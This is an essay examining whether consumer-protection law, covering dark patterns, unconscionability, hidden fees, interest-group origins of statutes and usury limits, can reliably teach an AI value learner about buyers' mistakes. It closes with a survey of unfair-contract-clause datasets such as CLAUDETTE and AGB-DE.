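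The objection that a new ban would overlap with existing rules is weakest for ordinary online shops, because Article 25 of the Digital Services Act never applied to them. It is stronger for large platforms, which have been subject to several of these rules for years without consistent enforcement, and a new ban will not help much if it isn't enforced either.

### Where persuasion ends

Some interface designs fall between persuasion, such as a salesman praising his pans, and deception, such as his lying about the stock. These designs are harder to classify, and the definitions in use differ on where to draw the line.

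The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) describes dark patterns as tricks that push people into decisions they might not otherwise make. Without the word "tricks", this description would also cover every successful advertisement. A shopper who books a holiday after seeing a photograph of a beach might not have booked it otherwise, but she may be happy with her decision.

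Luguri and Strahilevitz's definition covers only designers who act knowingly. That would excuse a company whose software tries a thousand layouts and keeps whichever one sells the most subscriptions, even if that layout works by confusing people. Article 10 avoids this problem because its test is a design's likely effect, regardless of intent.

Checking whether a design makes a false claim is a clearer test, and it works well for fake stock levels and countdown timers that restart. But every screen of an obstructive cancellation process can be accurate. Regulators can test for obstruction by comparing the number of clicks it takes to cancel with the number it takes to sign up, as the click-to-cancel rule would have done. This doesn't require a theory of what the customer wants, but it can go wrong when an extra step protects her. Most people would want a service to ask twice before deleting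 ten years of photographs, and even the EU's withdrawal button requires a second click.

Nagging is even harder to regulate. CCIA Europe warns that the ban on repeatedly asking users to reconsider could also cover reminders to turn on two-step login or review privacy settings. Lawmakers could exempt security reminders on the assumption that users benefit from better security and would welcome the reminder, but a seller of identity-theft plans would make the same claim about its product.

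The general ban in Article 10 doesn't resolve such cases. To decide whether a design has distorted someone's behaviour, a judge needs to know how that person would have behaved without it. An experiment can measure the difference between two screens, but somebody has to choose which screen counts as undistorted. Two equal buttons seem a fair baseline for the identity-theft plan, but the order of search results has no equally obvious baseline, since some result has to come first.

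The blacklist is firmer because it names specific designs. The proposal would always forbid a shop to preselect an extra the customer hasn't asked for, such as travel insurance. Yet British law requires employers to use a similar default for pensions, enrolling eligible workers unless they opt out. Lawmakers treat the two defaults differently largely because they assume that most people want a pension and don't want the insurance. A value learner could copy that assumption from the statutes, but it couldn't infer it from the design of the form.

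## Whether the rules condemn the buyer's error or the seller's exploitation

A shop that ticks the travel insurance box in advance makes money from customers who overlook it, whereas an employer that enrols a worker in a pension has to pay contributions. Lawmakers may object mainly to the shop's profit, and care about the customers' mistakes only because those mistakes produce it.

A serious objection to using consumer law as a record of choice errors is that lawmakers and courts mostly act against exploitation, in which one party gains unfairly from another's weakness. They have little reason to act when a mistake profits nobody, so people may choose badly where no rule exists. A trader can also exploit someone who has made the best choice open to her, so a rule against a practice doesn't show that anyone chose badly. If the objection is right, a value learner that studied the rules would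 learn which selling methods lawmakers dislike but very little about how buyers go wrong.

### Error and exploitation apart

The objection assumes that error and exploitation can occur separately. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | The other party gains unfairly | Nobody gains unfairly |
|---|---|---|
| The chooser errs | A hotel guest doesn't notice a $20 charge for phone calls | A worker means to save for retirement but never gets round to it |
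| The chooser does not err | A man signs over his car because someone threatens to hurt him. A woman takes a very expensive loan because nobody offers a cheaper one | A keen cook pays the usual price for $450 pans she has wanted for years |

The guest could have brought her own phone, which would have been perhaps $10 worth of trouble. Instead she paid the hotel $20 for a service that costs it almost nothing, so she is $10 worse off than she needed to be.

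If the worker had put aside £50 a month for ten years, he would have £6,000 before interest. He spent the money on things that mattered less to him, but no shop treated him unfairly, so he has no claim under consumer law. British lawmakers responded to people like him by requiring automatic enrolment, but through pensions law. A value learner would therefore miss fewer such errors if it studied more than consumer statutes.

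A woman needs her car to get to work and will lose $500 in wages without it. The repair costs $300, and the only willing lender charges a $90 fee. The repair and the fee cost her $390, so borrowing leaves her $110 better off than refusing the loan. If a $30 fee would cover the lender's costs and risk, the lender is charging three times that because she has nowhere else to go.

Whether the loan counts as exploitation is open to dispute. Cserne (2008), in *Freedom of Choice and Paternalism in Contract Law*, explains a common distinction between threats, which reduce a person's options, and offers, which add to them. The loan looks like an offer, but whether it is one depends on the baseline, which could be what she might reasonably expect, what she does expect, or what she is entitled to. If she is entitled to credit at a fair price, the lender is withholding something it owes her. The choice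 of baseline doesn't affect whether she made a mistake. Like the man who signed over his car, she chose the better of two bad options.

### When "unenforceable" does not mean "mistaken"

Courts will not enforce the man's contract, and they might not enforce the woman's, since the decisions on unfair prices that Russell collected include some about payday loans. A value learner that assumes every contract a court refuses to enforce was a mistake will conclude that the man should have refused to sign. An assistant acting on that conclusion would advise him to defy the person threatening him. It would also advise the woman to turn down the loan, which would cost her $110.

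To explain why both of them chose "wrongly", the learner might infer that people in urgent need have a faulty planner, and then give less weight to their other choices too. Suppose courts void 100 contracts, 60 signed by people who were confused and 40 by people who had no better option. The learner would be wrong about the 40, nearly all of them poor or desperate, because people with money and alternatives seldom knowingly accept such terms. It would therefore discount the choices of poor people in particular.

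Courts have good reasons to void a contract signed under threat, even though signing was sensible. By the time of the lawsuit the danger has passed, and people have less reason to make threats if the resulting contracts aren't binding. Voiding expensive loans is riskier, since lenders may stop making them. Cserne cites Michael Trebilcock's observation that prohibitions hardly ever give people more options. Trebilcock allows for exceptions, such as Britain's laws against child labour, which may have encouraged the later growth of public schooling.

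### What the statutes require

Under section 45(n) of title 15 of the U.S. Code (2018), the Federal Trade Commission may declare a practice unfair only if it meets three conditions:

- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

None of these conditions mentions a mistake, and the one about avoidable injury excludes many mistakes. If a notice beside the hotel phone states the charge clearly, a guest who ignores it could reasonably have avoided paying, so the charge is probably not unfair, even though she made a mistake. If the hotel hides the charge until checkout, she can't reasonably avoid it, and the practice may well be unfair. The statute therefore does more to cover mistakes that sellers make hard to avoid than mistakes that buyers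 could easily prevent.

The woman with the broken car can't avoid the $90 fee either, though she made no error. Her loan may still be lawful under the condition about benefits, since she is better off with it. But a company that adds an unauthorised charge to a customer's bill would probably fail all three parts of the test, and that customer made no choice. A finding of unfairness shows that consumers suffered harm they couldn't reasonably avoid, but not whether they misjudged anything.

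EU law supports the objection in another way. The right of withdrawal and the 2005 directive on unfair practices apply only when a trader deals with a consumer. If a neighbour talks a woman into buying his old pans after an hour of flattery, she has neither protection, although she could have made the same mistake with a salesman. The restriction could still partly reflect a belief about errors. A professional who makes the same pitch every day learns what works, so people probably make more mistakes with traders than with neighbours.

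Other rules apply when nobody has done anything wrong. A minor can cancel a fair contract with an honest shop. According to Cserne, minors can use this right to escape purchases that merely turned out badly, and as a result many adults won't deal with them unless another adult guarantees the debt. The right does discourage traders from exploiting the young, but a rule aimed only at exploitation would not penalise honest shops. The rule on drunken contracts comes closer to requiring wrongdoing, because it applies only if the other party had reason to know how drunk the person was.

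A buyer who uses a cooling-off period doesn't have to accuse the seller of anything. Yet the FTC's *Cooling Off Rule* makes it "unfair and deceptive" for a doorstep seller to fail to tell buyers about the right to cancel. Congress gave the FTC power over unfair or deceptive practices, so the agency naturally wrote the rule as a duty that sellers could breach. An AI system that learned human values by reading the rule literally would conclude that the rule concerns only sellers' misconduct, although several witnesses at the 1971 hearings had described buyers who didn't want what they bought.

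### Shiffrin and the refusal to help

Seana Shiffrin gives the most developed version of the exploitation view, which Spector (2006) sets out and criticises in *A Contractarian Approach to Unconscionability*. Shiffrin calls an act paternalistic if someone substitutes her judgement for another person's, on a matter that is properly his to decide, because she thinks her judgement is better. Suppose a smoker asks a friend to buy him cigarettes. She is being paternalistic if she refuses because she thinks he is wrong to smoke, but not if she refuses because she doesn't want to contribute to his illness, which is a decision about her own conduct.

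Shiffrin thinks judges can refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract because enforcing it would help one party exploit the other. A creditor who sues is asking the state to use its power on his behalf, and the state may decline. The judge in Ora Lee Williams's case could then have refused to help the furniture store without deciding whether she was wrong to buy the stereo. Shiffrin assumes that the parties are responsible, well enough informed and acting voluntarily. She also thinks the refusal can be justified even if it makes the economy less efficient and leaves less money to redistribute. If judges reason as she suggests, we can't learn from their verdicts which choices were mistakes.

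Spector makes two main objections. First, judges sometimes rewrite a contract, for example by lowering the interest rate, which goes beyond staying out of someone else's wrongdoing. Second, he doubts that a contract can normally be unfair if both sides gave free and informed consent. He thinks grossly one-sided terms matter mainly as evidence of a flaw in how the parties reached agreement.

Spector's view would make unconscionability verdicts more useful to a value learner, but a verdict still wouldn't always mean that the buyer had made a mistake. He counts necessity as a defect in consent, along with fraud and coercion, so the woman who needs her car might have given defective consent without making any mistake.

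Sepe, in *Freedom of Contract*, raises a practical difficulty for the moral case against enforcing contracts. Some creditors, such as a large company that can cut off a customer's phone, can get people to pay without going to court. Refusing to enforce contracts favours them over creditors who depend on the courts.

Anthony Kronman, a law professor at Yale, doubted that the facts alone can settle whether a contract was voluntary. In a 1980 argument that Spector discusses, he points out that no fact explains why force should make an agreement involuntary while fraud should not. We also cannot say whether a seller who conceals valuable information has violated the buyer's freedom until we have decided whether the seller is entitled to profit from what he knows. Anyone who says "she did not really agree" is therefore making a normative assumption about which ways of taking advantage are acceptable.

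In a later essay on paternalism, Kronman argued that limits on contracts have several justifications. He traced cooling-off periods and minors' rights to a concern for sound judgement, and the ban on selling oneself into slavery to a concern for personal integrity. He explained warranties that buyers cannot waive by efficiency and a fair distribution of wealth. On this account, cooling-off periods and minors' rights are evidence of what the law considers a mistake, unlike non-waivable warranties. Duncan Kennedy similarly argued that distributive and paternalist motives explain compulsory terms far better than a wish to correct unequal bargaining power.

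Judges may also be applying wider policies when they call a term unconscionable. *The Illusory Promise of the Unconscionability Defense* (2025) largely agrees with Justice Antonin Scalia, who argued in a dispute over an arbitration clause that what California's courts called unconscionability was in substance an argument from public policy. A ruling on that ground need not mean that the customer misjudged the clause, or even that the company exploited her.

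### Contracts built around mistakes

The work of the law professor Oren Bar-Gill suggests a reply to the exploitation objection. Sellers often exploit buyers through their mistakes, so an exploitative contract can be a good clue to what buyers get wrong. In *Competition and Consumer Protection*, Bar-Gill (2011) describes contracts with two prices, one that every buyer notices and one that naive buyers overlook. A contract priced at 4 and 2 has the same total cost as one priced at 0 and 6. A naive buyer thinks the first costs 4 and the second is free, so she picks the second. Bar-Gill points to the mobile phones that companies give away with two-year contracts.

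In his chapter of the Swedish Competition Authority's *The Pros and Cons of Consumer Protection* (2012), Bar-Gill argues that competition can make this worse. A monopolist can offer a good product even if buyers underrate it, but a seller with rivals has to offer what looks best to buyers or lose them to a company that does.

Bar-Gill's method also helps explain why exploiting some mistakes remains lawful. He asks whether buyers systematically misjudge a product, whether sellers respond to the error, whether the result reduces welfare, and whether the law can improve matters. Lawmakers may leave a real mistake alone because they can't find a good remedy, and judges may lack the power to act. According to the Swedish volume, a British precedent left little scope for legal action against charges such as overdraft fees.

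This reply answers only part of the objection. It applies to the hotel guest, but the worker without a pension made a mistake that no seller designed, and the woman who took the expensive loan understood it.

### Why competition may not remove a hidden fee

Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* shows why a rival may fail to win customers by exposing an exploitative fee. In its example, a room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Extras such as phone calls and parking cost Hilton nothing, but it charges guests $20 for them. A careful guest can avoid the extras with $10 worth of inconvenience. Naive guests ignore the extras when they choose a hotel. If every guest is naive, competition pushes the price of a room down to $80, and the hotel breaks even.

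A rival called Transparent charges $100 with free extras and warns the public that Hilton charges for them. Guests who heed the warning learn to avoid Hilton's extras, so a stay there costs them $80 plus $10 of inconvenience, still less than $100 at Transparent. The warning costs Hilton money and helps its guests, but it brings Transparent no business. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

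Most real markets contain both kinds of customer. Let α be the share of naive guests, F the highest fee a hotel can charge for extras, and e the cost of avoiding them. A hotel can hide the fee and collect F from naive guests only, or advertise a fee of e, which everyone will pay. Hiding it brings in more if

αF > e.

Here that means more than half the guests must be naive. With full competition, the room then costs $100 − αF.

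| Naive guests | Price of room | Fee for extras | Total cost to a naive guest | Total cost to a careful guest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $85 | $20, hidden | $105 | $95 |
| 40% | $90 | $10, advertised | $100 | $100 |

In the first row, the hotel makes $5 on each naive guest and loses $15 on each careful one. With three naive guests for every careful one, it breaks even, and the careful guests benefit from the others' mistakes. Gabaix and Laibson describe a similar opportunity for careful credit card customers, who could move a debt to a card charging 0% and never use that card to buy anything.

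If a regulator required hotels to include the extras in the price of a room, everyone would pay $100. Naive guests would save $5 each and careful guests would lose $5 each. Guests would gain $2.50 on average, because the careful quarter of them would no longer spend $10 each to avoid extras that cost nothing to supply.

The model complicates the objection, because the hotel makes no profit overall but naive guests still lose money. A regulator who looked only for unfair profits would find nothing to condemn. In practice, firms may keep some of what naive customers lose. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka argue in the Swedish volume that banks can't return all their hidden fees as sign-up bonuses, because some people would take the bonus and never use the account.

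Hidden fees might also help a value learner estimate how common a mistake is. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought their printer, although the ink could cost ten times as much as the printer over the printer's lifetime. Buyers who don't know a price aren't necessarily making a mistake, since a sensible buyer who can't find the price will assume it is high. If all buyers reasoned that way, firms would gain nothing by hiding prices. If hotels keep hiding a $20 fee that guests could avoid for $10, their model implies that more than half of the guests are naive.

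Experience makes hidden fees harder to sustain. Suppose each guest stays three times. If naive guests pay the fee twice before they learn to avoid it, the share of them needed to guarantee, in the model, that firms can keep hiding the fee rises from 50% to 75%. If they learn after one stay, no share is high enough. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that customers pay fewer bank fees the longer they have had their accounts, but new customers keep arriving and firms keep inventing new charges.

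The model also helps locate the mistake. A naive guest who learns about the fee will still book the $85 room, because it remains her cheapest option. Her mistake was therefore leaving her phone at home, not booking the room. A value learner that labelled the whole stay a mistake would steer her to the more expensive hotel.

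## Interest groups and the origins of consumer statutes

A business can profit from consumer law by persuading lawmakers to ban a rival's product, claiming that the ban protects buyers. A value learner that treated such a ban as a judgment about buyers' mistakes would learn what the business wanted instead.

### Why small groups often win

Suppose that banning a cheap food would cost each of 10 million households $1 a year and earn 100 producers of a more expensive food $80,000 each. Households would lose $10 million in total and the producers would gain $8 million. But no household will spend an afternoon fighting the ban to save $1, while every producer has good reason to help pay for a lobbyist. The economist Mancur Olson explained that large groups find it hard to organise because members bear the full burden of their own efforts but share the benefits with everyone else, so most leave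 the work to others.

According to ProMarket (2021), the Chicago economist George Stigler took from Olson the conclusion that compact groups of producers organise more successfully. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves its interests. An industry seldom asks for cash, because new firms would enter and claim a share. It prefers rules that keep out newcomers or hold back substitutes.

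Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. Limits were looser where farmers owned more lorries, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so had less to fear from lorries. They were also looser where roads were better, as one would expect if states wanted to protect their roads. Together these three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheeled lorries, but only a quarter for six-wheeled ones. Texas and Louisiana allowed a lorry to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains, even though the damage to the road would be the same.

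Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, formalized Stigler's argument and showed that the costs of using politics limit how much the winners gain, so an industry rarely gets everything it wants. According to Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, Stigler's original version could not explain why producers would benefit from some rules, such as having to charge the same electricity rate to a customer beside the grid and one 500 miles away.

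Lobbyists do best when they have a respectable cause. Yandle gave the standard example in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists campaign for laws that close bars on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the same laws because drinkers will buy from them instead. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the government and was surprised that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. One weakness is that almost any law benefits some business, so finding a business that gains from a law doesn't show that the moral argument for it is wrong.

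Lobbying makes a statute weaker evidence of mistakes without making it worthless. Suppose that buyers commonly misjudge one product in five, and that a legislature left to itself would ban 60% of those products and 10% of the others. The share of banned products that buyers commonly misjudge is then

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%.

Now suppose that rival producers want half of the products in each group banned, and always succeed. The legislature then bans 80% of the products that buyers misjudge and 55% of the others, so the share of banned products that buyers misjudge falls to 27%.

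### Filled milk and margarine

Filled milk is skimmed milk with vegetable oil in place of the butterfat. In the Filled Milk Act of 1923, Congress banned shipping it between states and declared it "injurious to the public health" and its sale "a fraud upon the public" (quoted in Above the Law's *A Footnote (4) To History*, 2025). According to Reason's *Spilled Milk* (2015), the dairy industry lobbied hard for the ban on its new low-cost competitor.

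The dairy farmers had a respectable cause. *Of Milk and the Constitution* (2017) explains that growing cities relied on milk to feed infants and young children, that scientists then thought milk contained essential nutrients, and that spoiled or adulterated milk was a real risk. A mother who bought filled milk for her baby, believing it was ordinary milk, made a mistake by her own standards. A clear label would have prevented that mistake, but the ban also stopped mothers who knew what filled milk was and wanted to save money. The ban remained even after Carolene Products added vitamins A and D to its version, which removed much of the nutritional objection.

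The U.S. Supreme Court, in *United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938), had upheld the Act without deciding whether filled milk was harmful. The justices thought it at least debatable whether to ban the product, restrict it or leave it alone, and held that the decision belonged to Congress. Their ruling is therefore not independent evidence about whether buyers were making a mistake.

A federal court eventually struck down the ban. *Constitutional Faces* (Blackman, 2012) quotes the court as observing that most states by then allowed filled milk if it was properly labelled, and that hardly anyone knew about the dangers of cholesterol in animal fat when Congress acted. *The True Story of Carolene Products* (Miller, 1997) reports that filled milk had returned to supermarkets, where a value learner trained on the 1923 Act would label every purchase of it a mistake.

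Stigler's examples include butter producers' wish to suppress margarine. American lawmakers also taxed margarine, which is hard to explain as protection for confused shoppers. If butter costs 30 cents and margarine 15 cents, a 10-cent tax on margarine does not help shoppers tell the two apart, but it cuts the saving from 15 cents to 5 for everyone who knows the difference and prefers the cheaper one.

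### Shopkeepers and doorstep sellers

Decades before buyers could cancel a doorstep purchase, many American towns banned uninvited doorstep selling. They copied Green River, Wyoming, which in 1931 made it an offence to call at a home to sell goods unless the occupants had asked. The First Amendment Encyclopedia links the original ban to salesmen who called while residents were trying to sleep. *Green River Ordinances* (Reynolds, 1983) reports that more than 400 cities adopted similar rules between 1935 and 1939.

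Reynolds describes several motives for opposing travelling sellers. Householders disliked the intrusion, and a salesman who took orders for later delivery might keep the money and never send the goods. But much of the opposition probably came from local shopkeepers, who had to pay rent, property taxes and year-round staff while travelling sellers undercut them.

The mix of motives behind these bans varied from town to town. In January 1935 police in Orangeburg, South Carolina, arrested a Fuller Brush Company salesman, although no resident had complained about him. In *City of Orangeburg v. Farmer* (1936), the Supreme Court of South Carolina found that the council had passed its ban at the request of the Retail Merchants Association, not because of complaints from householders. The salesman's evidence showed that many people liked buying at the door. The court struck down the ban, noting that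 it treated polite and rude salesmen alike.

Alexandria, Louisiana, had a ban with almost the same wording but a different history. Some householders had complained to the authorities about rude salesmen, and others did not want uninvited callers, even polite ones. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Breard v. Alexandria* (1951). It declined to consider whether such laws were common because of the "selfish influence of local merchants", and thought sellers should take that argument to legislators. Chief Justice Vinson, dissenting, thought the ban favoured local shops whether or not the council intended this. By then, courts in five states had upheld such bans and courts in eleven had rejected them.

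Few of these complaints were about bad purchases, and only those about fraud and sales pressure have much to do with mistaken choices. Someone who wants no callers at all prefers peace and quiet, and a ban satisfies that preference. The woman with the pots and pans might have welcomed a ban, but a neighbour who enjoyed choosing brushes in her own kitchen would have lost the chance to do so.

### Who gained from usury limits

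Supporters of usury limits gave arguments ranging from the sinfulness of lending at interest to the foolishness of idle heirs. In *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, Benmelech and Moskowitz (2010) examined which American states had strict limits and when, using the legal maximum rates and the penalties for exceeding them in 33 states between 1787 and 1891. Seventeen of these states abolished their ceiling at some point.

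Their theory is that a ceiling on interest rates can protect established businesses from competition. Suppose a wealthy merchant can borrow at 5%, while a newcomer with no property to offer as security would have to pay 9%. A 6% ceiling doesn't affect the merchant, but it stops the newcomer from borrowing. It may also make the merchant's loans cheaper, because lenders have fewer customers to choose from.

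The interest-rate ceilings seem to have held back small borrowers. Lending tended to grow in the year after a state raised its ceiling. A ceiling one percentage point higher was associated with about 5.7 points more growth in output per head over the next decade. The number of farms under 10 acres rose, while growth in the number of farms of 1,000 acres or more slowed.

Benmelech and Moskowitz measured the political power of the wealthy by whether a state let only landowners or taxpayers vote. They looked at how interest-rate ceilings changed within each state as it adopted or dropped these restrictions, controlling for nationwide changes. Ceilings were 1.32 percentage points lower on average when the restrictions applied.

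When market rates rose during financial crises, interest-rate ceilings began to hurt wealthy borrowers too, and states with and without restricted voting relaxed them. After a crisis, states with restricted voting tended to lower their ceilings again. These states were also 22 percentage points more likely to limit the creation of new companies. They did not relax those limits in a crisis, presumably because the limits did not hurt existing companies.

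Benmelech and Moskowitz found no link between strict usury ceilings and other help for debtors. One would expect such a link if lawmakers had wanted to protect poor borrowers. After the panic of 1819, nine frontier states passed laws that delayed the collection of debts, and five of them were also relaxing their usury limits in 1820. Banks don't seem to have been responsible for the limits either. Ceilings were lowest in states whose other laws suited established farmers and manufacturers.

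Benmelech and Moskowitz could not observe anyone's motives. They accept that lawmakers may have meant to protect the weak and harmed them by accident. They are also cautious about cause and effect, since a change in political ideas could have expanded voting rights and loosened the ceilings at about the same time. In 1850, states with more church seats per person had lower ceilings, so some people may have supported the ceilings for moral reasons rather than private gain.

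### Laws that industry could not stop

Organised sellers do not always win. Congress passed the CARD Act, and buyers gained the right to cancel doorstep purchases even though direct sellers fought it. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) finds the evidence of political distortion overwhelming but denies that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses. Another critic in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article.

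Consumers can win without organising if a political entrepreneur takes up their cause, meaning a politician or official who gains votes or a reputation by doing so. In the cheap food example, one ambitious senator could defend the households' $10 million. Yandle believed such people matter. Stigler had complained that the US airline regulator had not allowed a single new major airline since 1938, which fits his theory well, but the government later deregulated the airlines. Yandle attributed this partly to rising fuel prices and new aircraft, and partly to Alfred Kahn, who worked at the regulator.

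A scandal can also overcome the difficulty of organising because it angers many voters at once, as the television report on filthy kitchens did in Los Angeles. However, scandals do not draw attention to mistakes in proportion to how common or harmful they are, because some mistakes, such as failing to join a pension, are hard to show on television.

Many protections are popular, too, as Katz and Zamir found for mandatory rules. The Powell Tribune's *City council considers changes to door-to-door salesmen ordinance* reports that residents of Powell, Wyoming, liked their ban on doorstep selling, though the city stopped enforcing it because of legal doubts. A law's popularity is good evidence that it was not simply the result of industry lobbying, but weaker evidence that it corrects mistaken choices, because people may support banning things that only others buy.

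### Missing rules

Lobbyists also work to keep rules from applying to their clients. Alexandria's ban did not cover people selling milk, eggs, vegetables and other farm produce. The exemption doesn't help residents who want to sleep, since someone selling eggs disturbs them as much as someone selling magazines. It makes more sense as a rule about mistakes, because a buyer can inspect the eggs and refuse to buy again next week, whereas a magazine subscriber pays for issues she hasn't seen. But Vinson saw the exemption as a sign that the council had spared local businesses.

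A value learner would face the same uncertainty wherever a rule is missing, because the absence of a rule is poor evidence that people choose well. Congress left small-business cards out of the CARD Act, though shop owners presumably forget to pay their bills too. The $8 limit on late fees disappeared after a change of government.

### Telling a shared judgment from a bought one

Four tests would help a value learner decide how much weight to give a statute:

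- **Did unrelated places adopt it?** Independent lawmakers are unlikely to have answered to the same lobby. But 400 cities that copied one town's wording, each with its own worried shopkeepers, count for much less than 400 separate decisions.
- **Did it survive changes of government?** A rule that depends on one party or one group of voters probably reflects their interests.
- **Do the people it restricts support it?** Buyers who would give up an option of their own are the best witnesses. Support from regulated companies can be a bad sign. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of drug approval rules, whose costs large firms can bear far more easily than small ones.
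- **Did anyone document harm beforehand?** Complaints or data from before the law are harder to dismiss as excuses for it.

The table applies the tests to doorstep bans and to the American usury limits.

| Test | Doorstep bans | State usury limits |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated places | Weak: hundreds of cities, but one model | Strong: many cultures and nearly every state |
| Changes of government | Mixed: still in use in 1983, but many courts rejected them | Mixed: about half the states abolished them at some point |
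| Support from those restricted | Mixed: some householders asked for a ban, others liked buying at home | Weak: ceilings were higher where poorer men could vote |
| Harm documented first | Varies: complaints in Alexandria, none in Orangeburg | Weak: little data on borrowers' mistakes |

Sellers clearly opposed the doorstep bans. Time's *Slamming the Door* reports that three of their associations joined the salesman's appeal in the Alexandria case. We can learn little about buyers from this opposition, because the bans would take business from honest and dishonest sellers alike.

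Usury limits are unusually widespread. Bodenhorn lists Vedic law and the Koran alongside the Babylonian and Roman rules. But these societies may all have believed that lending at interest is wicked, which doesn't imply that borrowers misjudge their loans. The voting evidence is more informative. If poorer men had wanted protection from their own borrowing, interest ceilings should have fallen when these men gained the vote, but the ceilings tended to rise.

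The doorstep bans show why a value learner would need more than the text of a law to tell whose preferences the law reflects. Orangeburg and Alexandria used nearly the same words, but Alexandria's ban is some evidence that its residents disliked uninvited salesmen, while Orangeburg's is mainly evidence that its shopkeepers disliked them.

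## Turning legal judgments into training data

Shopkeepers in Orangeburg got the ban on doorstep selling they wanted, and many other laws have similar origins. Some AI researchers still regard law as the best available record of human values. Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, concedes that law partly reflects who has held political power, but calls it "the most legitimate computational comprehension of societal values available".

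### Aligning AI through law

Developers can't put a value on every action an AI system might take in every situation, so they train it on a small sample and rely on it to generalise. Nay considers taking the values in that sample from surveys, volunteers who label ethical dilemmas or the developers' own beliefs, but objects that none of these has an authoritative way of combining what different people want. Legislatures do, and if people disagree about what a law requires, a court can decide. Until it does, lawyers can give an opinion.

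This argument supports law as a guide to what a society endorses, which may differ from what one buyer wants.

More recent work also has broader aims. Kolt and colleagues describe three ways to use law. An AI system could obey legal rules, reason about its instructions as lawyers reason about statutes, or borrow legal concepts for handling trust and cooperation. A system that obeyed legal rules would not lie to sell a product, even if the law against fraud applied only to humans. Caputo argues that law and alignment have the same structure, so methods from one may work in the other. He recommends pairing general principles with decided cases that show how to apply them.

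Critics doubt that computers can learn much from legal decisions. In 2001 Cass Sunstein argued that AI could not reason like a lawyer, because deciding which earlier case resembles a new one requires a value judgement. Caputo replies that alignment researchers are now trying to supply the values Sunstein found missing. The legal realists had raised an older objection, that rules often fail to settle a case. Later scholars added that outcomes depend on who holds power.

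In *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, Steging and Zbiegień (2025) object that researchers who train models on past cases treat each outcome as a fact, even though it might have been different if someone had settled or appealed.

None of these researchers has trained a value learner on consumer law's judgments about buyers' mistakes. Others have trained classifiers to find unfair clauses in consumer contracts, and their datasets are the obvious place to start.

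### The available data

The best-known collection is the CLAUDETTE corpus (Lippi, Pałka and colleagues, 2019), which contains the online terms of 50 companies, including Facebook, Netflix and Uber. Three annotators looked for eight types of clause, such as those that limit the company's liability or let it change the terms at will. They graded each clause as clearly fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair under EU law. "Potentially unfair" often means that nobody has ruled on the question. The annotators always gave this grade to clauses that let a company change its terms, because the Court of Justice had not yet judged one.

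To check the labels, two annotators separately labeled ten more contracts. Their agreement was 0.871 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Other researchers have built on this corpus. *Memory networks for consumer protection* (Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues, 2020) doubled it to 100 contracts, kept the five hardest types of clause and added the legal reasons for calling each one unfair. *A Corpus for Multilingual Analysis of Online Terms of Service* (Drawzeski, Galassi and colleagues) annotated 25 contracts in English, German, Italian and Polish. *LexGLUE* (2021), a set of legal tests for language models, turned the original 50 contracts into a task called UNFAIR-ToS, in which a model labels a sentence with any types of unfair term it contains. The sentences are split chronologically, with about 5,500 for training, 2,300 for development and 1,600 for testing.

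For German law, Braun and Matthes (2024) built the dataset *AGB-DE* from the standard terms of online shops, gyms, phone companies and similar businesses. Five lawyers from two consumer organisations marked a clause as potentially void if they thought a consumer living in Germany could successfully challenge it in court.

| Collection | Size | Labelled unfair or void | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
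| CLAUDETTE | 50 contracts, 12,011 sentences | 1,032 (8.6%) | Three |
| CLAUDETTE, extended | 100 contracts, 21,063 sentences | 2,346 (11.1%) | Four legal experts |
| AGB-DE | 93 contracts, 3,764 clauses | 179 (4.8%) | Five consumer lawyers |

The German lawyers found the task harder than one would expect from the CLAUDETTE figure. On a small trial sample, two of them agreed on only 76% of the clauses. They disagreed only about what the law meant, often because a statute used a vague phrase such as "unreasonably long". Since they disagreed on 24% of the clauses, at least one of them must have flagged 12% or more. That is well above the final 4.8%, so the trial clauses may have been unusually difficult.

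The lawyers then settled on common interpretations and agreed to favour the consumer when in doubt. After that, only one lawyer read each clause, because a second reading would have cost too much. The project cost about €110,000, or €29 a clause.

Poland has an official register of abusive clauses, and its consumer protection office helped researchers make a dataset called Polish Abusive Clauses, according to *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). The dataset labels clauses as abusive or correct (*Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, 2025). Users would want to know whether "correct" means that an official approved the clause or only that nobody challenged it.

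Researchers have also collected dark patterns automatically. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Mathur and others that found thousands of them on 11,000 shopping websites, and another study that found at least one in 95% of 240 popular mobile apps. Enforcement decisions are another source, though each is a long document about one company.

### What the labels describe

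Almost all these labels describe clauses or sellers. For example, the terms of Academia.edu, a site for sharing research papers, let the company close the service at any time without notice, and the CLAUDETTE annotators marked this as clearly unfair. A student who wants to download one paper loses nothing by accepting this clause, but a professor who keeps the only copies of her papers there might be making a serious mistake. The label is the same for both, and the corpus contains no information about either person.

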